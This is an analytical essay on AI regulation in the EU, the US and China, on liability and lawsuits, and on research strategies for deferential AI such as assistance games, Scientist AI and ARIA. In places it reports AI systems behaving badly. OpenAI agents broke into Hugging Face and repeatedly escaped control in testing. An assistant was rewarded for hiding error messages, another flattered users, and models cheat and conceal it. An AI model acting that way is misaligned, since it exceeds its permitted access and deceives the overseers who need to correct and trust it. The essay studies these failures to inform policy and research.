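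The Act doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out the procedure. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, the provider chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and assesses the model against them before release. If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta did not. Under *Article 55*, a company that does not sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". This puts the burden of proof on the company, as Russell wants. But the company has to defend its way of managing risk, which is much easier than proving that the probability of failure is below a fixed limit.

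The penalties are substantial. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue, so losing access to the European market would hurt much more. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission began with a milder step on 29 August, sending formal requests for information, some of them about safety and outside evaluation.

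The code's preamble could eventually help Russell's approach. It recognises that signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art in safety, and that a provider who achieves equal or better safety more efficiently has advanced that state of the art. If a company showed that tracking uncertainty about the user halved unauthorised actions with little loss of ability, the Commission could reasonably ask the other signatories why they weren't doing the same. However, this would work best for a technique that competitors can add to their existing models. The Commission seems very unlikely to tell Google to replace Gemini with a different kind of system on the basis of the preamble alone.

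The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come closer to the off switch. Article 14 requires designs that let a person override the system or halt it with a stop button. It also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much, which was the problem with Claude Code's approval prompts. But an EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, a provider can satisfy Article 14 by putting an ordinary stop button on a system that has no beliefs about what people want.

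### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), its main requirements are that developers of the most advanced models publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

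New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and a new state office can write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that, before the start date, the state cut the maximum penalties by 90%, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

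A framework that a company must follow has some force. If OpenAI promised in its framework that its agents would ask before any irreversible action, and then shipped an agent that often didn't, California might have a case. But companies decide what to promise, and they can lower their legal risk by promising less, so the laws probably discourage the precise commitments about deference that would be most useful.

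California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and made them keep the ability to shut it down completely. The shutdown rule would have required something like the hard-coded override that Carey recommended, which works on any design. In September 2026, California added the first state rules on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Auditors make it harder for a developer to misreport what its model does, but the developer still decides how good the model has to be.

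### The federal government

The federal government has passed no comparable statute, and the White House has put much of its effort into limiting the states. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The following March, the administration asked Congress to establish that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Such a law would rule out a California version of Russell's standard. Neither the order nor the request overrides a state law by itself.

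Another order, in June 2026, created a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the section authorises no mandatory licensing. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

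The government has gone further than this in practice, when the Commerce Department got Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for a couple of weeks. But a developer can't plan around occasional interventions like that. Before spending years on a safer design, it would need to know what the design has to achieve and that its competitors will face the same test.

Congress is considering a more definite proposal. A draft that a Republican and a Democrat circulated in June would have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from an AI that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries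 out a cyberattack or acts harmfully without meaningful oversight. An agent could send salary files to the wrong team every day and stay far below that threshold. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to such a provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI". At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would double ten times in that period.

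The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed to let stronger state laws stand, with the federal rules as a minimum. Her version matters for preference-uncertain agents because it would let a large state try a real safety standard first.

### China

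China comes closest to approving products in advance, though for different reasons. Under its generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, providers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. Regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service, and other laws add fines.

The accompanying technical standard sets pass marks. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Much of this concerns political content, so a developer can pass by filtering the model's answers, whatever the model's design.

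The two refusal limits would make a good template for a test of deference, though. The test could require an agent to ask in at least 95% of cases where a question is clearly worth the user's time, and in no more than 5% of cases where it clearly isn't. Li and colleagues' trained model, which asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones, would fail both requirements.

| Rules | What the developer has to do | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Penalty |
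|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Test, reduce risk, report incidents | The developer, subject to review | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restricted access |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
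| White House accord | Set up controls and outside audits | The developer | None |
| China, public chatbots | Pass an assessment and register | The regulator | Suspension; fines under other laws |

None of these rules takes a stronger product off the market because of how it makes decisions. They help small newcomers slightly by exempting them. A university spin-off with an assistance-game agent would fall far below California's revenue threshold, and probably below the 10²⁵ training operations at which the EU presumes a model to be among the most advanced. But the savings on compliance are tiny compared with the cost of developing a competitive model.

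### Paying for harm

Liability could do more, because it makes a developer care about losses that fall on other people. In the earlier example of a 99% reliable agent whose mistakes cost 1,000 points, the user bears only 20 of them, so a question is worth just 0.2 points to the user. Now suppose the developer has to pay for the other 980 points in one case out of ten, and passes this expense on to its customers. A question is then worth

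0.01 × (20 + 0.1 × 980) = 1.18 points,

almost six times as much. If the developer always had to pay, a question would be worth the full 9.9 points that it is worth to society as a whole.

This standard would reward an agent for knowing when to ask, without requiring anyone to define safety in advance. A language model with a wrapper would benefit just as much as an agent built from scratch. An agent with explicit probabilities would also leave a record for the court, which could sometimes hurt its maker. If a log showed that the agent had estimated a 4% chance of wiping a hospital's database and carried on, the maker would have difficulty defending that decision to a jury.

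Under a California law cited in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), a developer can't escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The main weakness of liability is that a company can't pay for damage far beyond what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disasters that worry Russell most. Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

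### The November lawsuits

Two cases filed in San Francisco in November 2026 would test how far existing law reaches. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that the way it develops and tests models is a public nuisance. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says in its complaint that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

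IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would come to $200,000, though a court might count differently. The other remedies matter more. California wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and the court to order changes in how the company operates. Such an order would most likely cover test environments and monitoring. It could make careless development expensive without affecting the choice of which kind of agent to build.

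Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under the same unfair-competition law. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. A lasting injunction would change the race more than any statute. A design 12 months behind the five companies would catch up in a year if it kept improving at the old rate.

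But the order would bind only those five. Moonshot is only about three months behind, so customers who wanted more capable AI could soon get it from China. The order would also apply to any more capable system, safe or not, so Google couldn't launch a preference-uncertain agent that outperformed Gemini, even with a proof of its safety.

A narrower demand comes closer to Russell's idea. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the states also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values. This would place the burden of proof on the developer and allow a safe design. A judge would still have to decide what counts as ensuring alignment, which researchers can't yet agree on. Florida has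 asked for a ban on new OpenAI models without outside oversight, which a court could supervise more easily. That motion was still pending in mid-November, and no court had ruled on California's claims.

### Proposals that go further

In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed to keep advanced AI off the market until its developer had taken part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A power to halt is easier to legislate than a standard because officials can use it without first defining safety, but it would leave developers unsure which models will be allowed.

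The same month, more than 200 prominent people called for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Russell's Berkeley centre was among the organisers. In October 2025, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Russell signed the letter and described it less as a ban than as a demand for adequate safety measures. Of all these proposals, the prohibition would help a provably safe design most, because the first design to convince scientists could be the only one on the market. But it would cover only systems far beyond people's abilities, so today's assistants could keep competing as before.

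Governments have moved more slowly. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that it has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. He wanted the framework to begin around the time the red-lines campaign had hoped to finish its agreement.

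### Support and resistance

The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. In an NBC exit poll at the November elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidates, though some were probably thinking about electricity bills. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

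These answers show that a safety standard could be popular in principle, but none of the questions mentioned giving anything up. People who use AI every day might answer differently if the standard meant going back to last year's assistant.

The resistance comes from the White House and much of the industry. Trump argues that restrictions would help Chinese competitors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It wants one national rulebook instead, and estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

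Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone votes they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. They might find those votes for a bill on audits and incident reports, but a law that took the leading American models off sale would be much harder to pass. Trump has also put pressure on Europe. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, he warned that it would pay "a very big price".

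### The case for resilience

Some people want more government action but don't want limits on designs. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They call for institutional reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience includes patching software faster, keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

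Their case is stronger because a safety standard is hard to write. A hospital can improve its backups this year without waiting for a definition of loss of control. Better backups also protect it from open-weight models and from agents running in countries that ignore the standard.

OpenAI's leaders have made a similar argument in their own interest. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief executive and chief scientist, compare AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison works partly against them, because roads became safer through rules for drivers, roads and vehicles. American law has required carmakers to fit seat belts since 1968, and the emissions rules of the 1970s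 forced them to make much larger changes to their cars.

Resilience also works best against harm that people notice in time and can repair. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and the company survived it. If Russell is right about the worst cases, there may be no chance to recover, and only the AI's design or a decision not to build it would help. For more ordinary failures, resilience makes every company's agents less dangerous, which weakens the argument for banning the stronger ones. A preference-uncertain agent would then have to win customers by being more useful.

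## Should researchers replace learned systems or adapt them?

Whether preference-uncertain agents get a chance to win customers depends partly on what their advocates work on now. These researchers could build the agents as a separate kind of AI, or add their principles to learned systems. They could also use the theory to find faults in how companies train models, or develop designs for a time when a law or an accident creates demand for them. In his 2024 talk, Russell advised doing "all of the above", but he was speaking about a whole field, and a research group with one budget has to choose.

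### Safe AI, or AI made safe

Russell's slogan is that the task is to make safe AI, not to make AI safe. He wants developers to choose parts with known properties and work out from those properties how the whole system will behave. He says developers who did this properly wouldn't have to do any testing. That goes further than the practice in aviation and nuclear power, the industries he holds up as models, where engineers still test after doing the calculations.

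Russell calls the result well-founded AI and suggests probabilistic programming as one way to build it. In a probabilistic program, people write down how the data could have come about, and a general algorithm infers the likely causes. Russell's group used the method to detect nuclear tests. Their program described how an explosion or an earthquake sends waves through the ground and how often a station misses the signal, and the algorithm inferred from real recordings which events had happened. An engineer can question every assumption in such a program. In an assistant, the user's preferences would be among the hidden causes, and their messages and actions would be the data. But physicists understand how waves travel through rock much better than anyone understands how a person's preferences lead to their messages and actions.

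This strategy succeeds if scaling stalls because learned systems lack necessary concepts, as Russell expects, or if governments ban the systems scaling produces. Well-founded systems also have to do jobs whose rules people don't already know. The strategy is failing if, in several years, they still do well only in fields like seismology while learned systems keep taking over general work.

Russell also asked for new institutions: an international association for AI safety, a global-scale research institute, and companies that build provably safe AI on a scale comparable to today's developers. The association now exists and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. No company building provably safe AI has come close to that scale. The closest equivalent is a nonprofit in Montreal, whose design is quite different from Russell's.

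### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. Unlike Russell's agent, which has the goal of serving people but is uncertain about their preferences, Bengio's system is meant to have no goals. It takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true, and people can build other software around those probabilities.

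*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind Scientist AI. Suppose someone posts online that a wild mushroom is safe to eat. A language model learns to produce posts like that one. Scientist AI would record only that this person made the claim, and would treat the mushroom's safety as a separate, hidden fact that helps explain what this person, other foragers and poison clinics have all written. Training rewards the system for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after it releases a prediction, because otherwise it might learn to make predictions that steer people.

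A guardrail checks each answer before release. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor, compared with giving no answer. For example, if the chance of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it, answering raises the odds about tenfold, so a fivefold limit would block the answer.

The main theorem takes on the problem Shah raised, that training may find a program that behaves well for the wrong reasons. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

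C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a major harm would take many false "safe" verdicts that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Nobody has measured either number in a working system. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The step that separates claims from facts is specified only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm.

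Bengio's argument doesn't apply to assistance games, because any agent that shares a person's reward has a stake in the outcome. AssistanceZero's training, for example, rewarded it for what happened to the house. Anyone convinced by Bengio's reasoning would have to count that against Russell's design.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum essay, objects that training on human data brings back the original problem of an AI that can play a malicious character. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by recording text as claims that people made. Only experiments can show whether a network would keep what people claim separate from what is true.

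Bengio is optimistic that agents built this way could compete. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him on its podcast, he thinks they might even be more capable because they would reason better. Wiblin, the interviewer, stresses in his summary that the plan mainly changes the training objective and the format of the data, rather than rebuilding everything from scratch. A frontier-scale model would still cost billions of dollars.

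LawZero had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million more, which LawZero plans to spend on researchers, its own computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin (LawZero, 2026). C$300 million is a very large sum for safety research, but American companies are spending that much on AI capital investment about every three hours in 2026.

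The plan has also become more urgent. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. By November, in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he said that he expected things to go wrong sooner than he had thought and that LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals. He now wants to show that a different training method can produce models that don't cheat and hide it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that Scientist AI will first be used to block harmful actions by models such as Claude and Gemini.

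LawZero's alternative to learned systems will first reach the market as a guardrail added to them. Bengio had proposed this use from the start, so it isn't exactly a retreat. His group also depends on existing models for its research, and he said in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that it was taking advantage of the leading open-weight ones.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, changed course more sharply when its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme moved money from training AI models to building verification tools. David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, had planned a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for working with mathematical models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he cancelled it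 shortly before applications closed because every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought he would probably have chosen nobody, because many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon "come online" by default.

The programme, which Ammann now directs, later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had started from the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but progress in frontier AI had proved that wrong.

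Ammann expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027, and the results so far look mostly like groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. Dalrymple hopes frontier companies will train their models with the programme's open-source tools. A proof has to cover every case, so it would be much harder for a model to cheat on than a set of tests.

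By January 2026, Dalrymple had become more pessimistic about making advanced AI reliable. In Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he says that the necessary science probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that controlling the damage is the next best thing.

Two programmes are a small sample, and LawZero still intends to build its own kind of AI. But Dalrymple's reason for cancelling applies to anyone who plans to spend years developing an ability, because the leading models may have it before the project ends. It applies less to work on guarantees, because a frontier model may well become excellent at guessing what people want without anyone being able to prove that it will defer to them.

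### Where assistance-game researchers have gone

The researchers who developed assistance games have also moved towards language models. Laidlaw and colleagues ended their Minecraft paper with a plan for training chatbots. Hadfield-Menell co-wrote GOOD. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who studies how machines can infer people's goals, has used a language model to judge how well an instruction fits each plan a person might have in mind. Dragan co-wrote the study of a coding assistant that doesn't use a model of preferences, and both she and Shah took jobs in AI safety at Google DeepMind.

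Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, gives a rough idea of where researchers put their effort. It lists five papers. Russell co-wrote two of them, AssistanceZero and the paper on assistants that hide information. Dragan co-wrote three, two of which avoid inferring preferences altogether. None of the five is a step towards the assistant Russell described in his talk, built from parts that people understand. The list depends on its editors' choices and leaves out GOOD, so it doesn't show how much work there is. The entry's summary of the field's aims is more informative than the list. The aims are to understand what goes wrong when people take part in training, then build tools that help models learn what people want. They include diagnosing and retrofitting learned systems but not replacing them.

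An online post cited Shah as evidence that people now widely see assistance games as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, but Shah objected that this wasn't his view. Alex Turner, another safety researcher the post cited, did think them mostly irrelevant, "with moderate confidence". Shah separates the question of what an AI system should do from the question of how developers can get it to do that. Assistance games help to answer the first and deep learning is one answer to the second, so a developer can use both. Shah works on the second because he considers it more pressing. He also credited the framework with a successful prediction, because chatbots like ChatGPT turned out to be much like assistants, but he doubted that the research had done much to cause this.

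The case for adapting learned systems follows from Shah's distinction. If researchers have a good account of what an assistant should do, they can apply it to whichever systems are strongest without matching what the leading AI companies spend. The wrappers and small trained models described earlier suggest that this works in ordinary conversations. To succeed, it must also work in the companies' best models, including in rare situations where a mistake would be disastrous. The approach will have failed if models usually change as GPT-6.1 Astra did, becoming better at difficult tasks and worse at asking permission.

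### Using the theory to find faults

Hadfield-Menell treats assistance games as an analytical tool, which suggests a strategy that takes fewer resources. Researchers could model a training method as a game, work out how the best player would behave, and warn developers if that behaviour is bad. On AXRP, he said such models can reveal which designs are likely to fail and which research deserves funding. He favoured research on better methods for estimating uncertainty, especially about what people value. He added that the theory identifies goals but does not directly show how to reach them.

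He also thought that assistance games describe real products better than the usual academic set-up. In a typical paper, researchers collect data, train a model once and test it. But companies keep adjusting their models as the world and their own goals change, and the mathematics of an assistance game includes this continuing correction.

The finding that RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding error messages is a good example of diagnosis, because raters would struggle to notice the fault themselves. But the strategy works only if researchers use the theory to find problems before ordinary tests or customer complaints reveal them, and if developers act on the warnings. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days without game theory. The strategy would be failing if researchers mostly used assistance games to explain faults that were already public.

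### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences don't adequately represent what people value, though all these strategies largely assume they do. One reason they give is that some values have no common measure, a view Spizzirri shares.

A person can be torn between a career in music and one in medicine. If the two careers were equal in value to them, an extra €100 a year in medicine should make them prefer medicine, but for most people it wouldn't. If the careers were unequal, the person would already have had a preference. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so no value of θ describes this person, and an agent that keeps revising its belief about θ will become confident of something false.

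Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that rational choice theory doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable. A patient might badly want antibiotics for a viral infection, but a good doctor would still refuse. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system help negotiate them.

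Russell has a partial answer, because he uses "preferences" broadly to cover how people want their whole lives to go. The patient wants to be well more than they want the pills, and other patients don't want resistant bacteria. His answer is harder to apply to the career example.

If the critics are right, the mistake would be most damaging for someone who had spent ten years building an AI around a reward parameter. A company that adapts learned systems could change what its training rewards in the next model. The practice of asking when unsure could be kept in either case, since an agent can also be unsure which standard applies.

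### Waiting for a law or an accident

Advocates could instead keep designs ready until governments or customers want them. Catalytic converters are one precedent, but verified software is a closer parallel. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme's formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but larger systems took too much work to verify. AI is now making attacks more dangerous and could make proofs easier to produce, and ARIA is building on the earlier work.

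Formal oracles, which can only choose valid steps in a proof, would suit this strategy. Russell describes them as a possible "third option" if the world ever has to choose between shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff". People would still get some of the economic value of AI, such as safer cars and better medicines.

Preparing a new kind of agent in advance will be useful only if a future law or accident creates demand for such agents, and not just for audits and guardrails. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the response consisted of lawsuits, outside audits and promises of better controls. But two months later, when LawZero announced the Canadian and German funding, it cited recent incidents of AI systems crossing safety boundaries. The incidents may not have been decisive, since Bengio was already hoping for government support. Still, LawZero had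 a team and a research plan when the governments were ready to fund them, while advocates of assistance games had an assistant for Minecraft.

### When each strategy is the best bet

Much of this disagreement depends on p, the probability that learned systems will still be dominant in, say, ten years. Suppose four groups with equal budgets each follow one strategy, and score the benefit in points. If a strategy earns D points when learned systems stay dominant and N when something else replaces them, its expected value is

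p × D + (1 − p) × N.

The scores below are invented. Diagnosis gets the same score in both cases, on the assumption that what an assistant should do doesn't depend on the technology inside it.

| Strategy | D | N | Value at p = 50% | At p = 68% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a separate AI | 1 | 25 | 13 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| Retrofit | 12 | 2 | 7 | 8.8 | 11 |
| Diagnose | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
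| Prepare | 4 | 15 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 |

Building a separate AI is best when p is below about 67%, and retrofitting is best when p is above 70%. Between those values, diagnosis is best by a small margin. Russell and Shah could agree on every score in the table and still choose differently, because Russell expects the technology to change and Shah expected powerful AI to come from scaled-up deep learning.

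The 25 points for a separate AI assume an even chance that whatever replaces learned systems will suit Russell's principles rather than be another technology that nobody can inspect. If the chance of a suitable replacement is only one in five, the 25 falls to 10, and the 15 for preparation, which depends on the same chance, falls to 6. Diagnosis is then the best choice for any p between 11% and 70%. Building a separate AI is therefore justified only if one has some confidence that the replacement will suit Russell's principles, as well as doubts that deep learning will last.

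The value of preparation depends heavily on politics. Its 4 points are a 10% chance that a law or accident creates demand for the new design while learned systems are dominant, multiplied by a benefit of 40 points if that happens. At p = 90%, preparation scores higher than retrofitting once that chance passes about 26%. Someone who expects strict laws could reasonably prepare for them even while expecting scaling to continue.

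The scores also leave out how many people already work on each strategy. Researchers at Microsoft, Google and Amazon have trained models to ask better questions, so another university group might add little. If crowding halves the value of retrofitting to 5.5 points at p = 90%, diagnosis becomes the better choice for that group. A frontier company has more reason to retrofit, because nobody else can retrain its strongest models.
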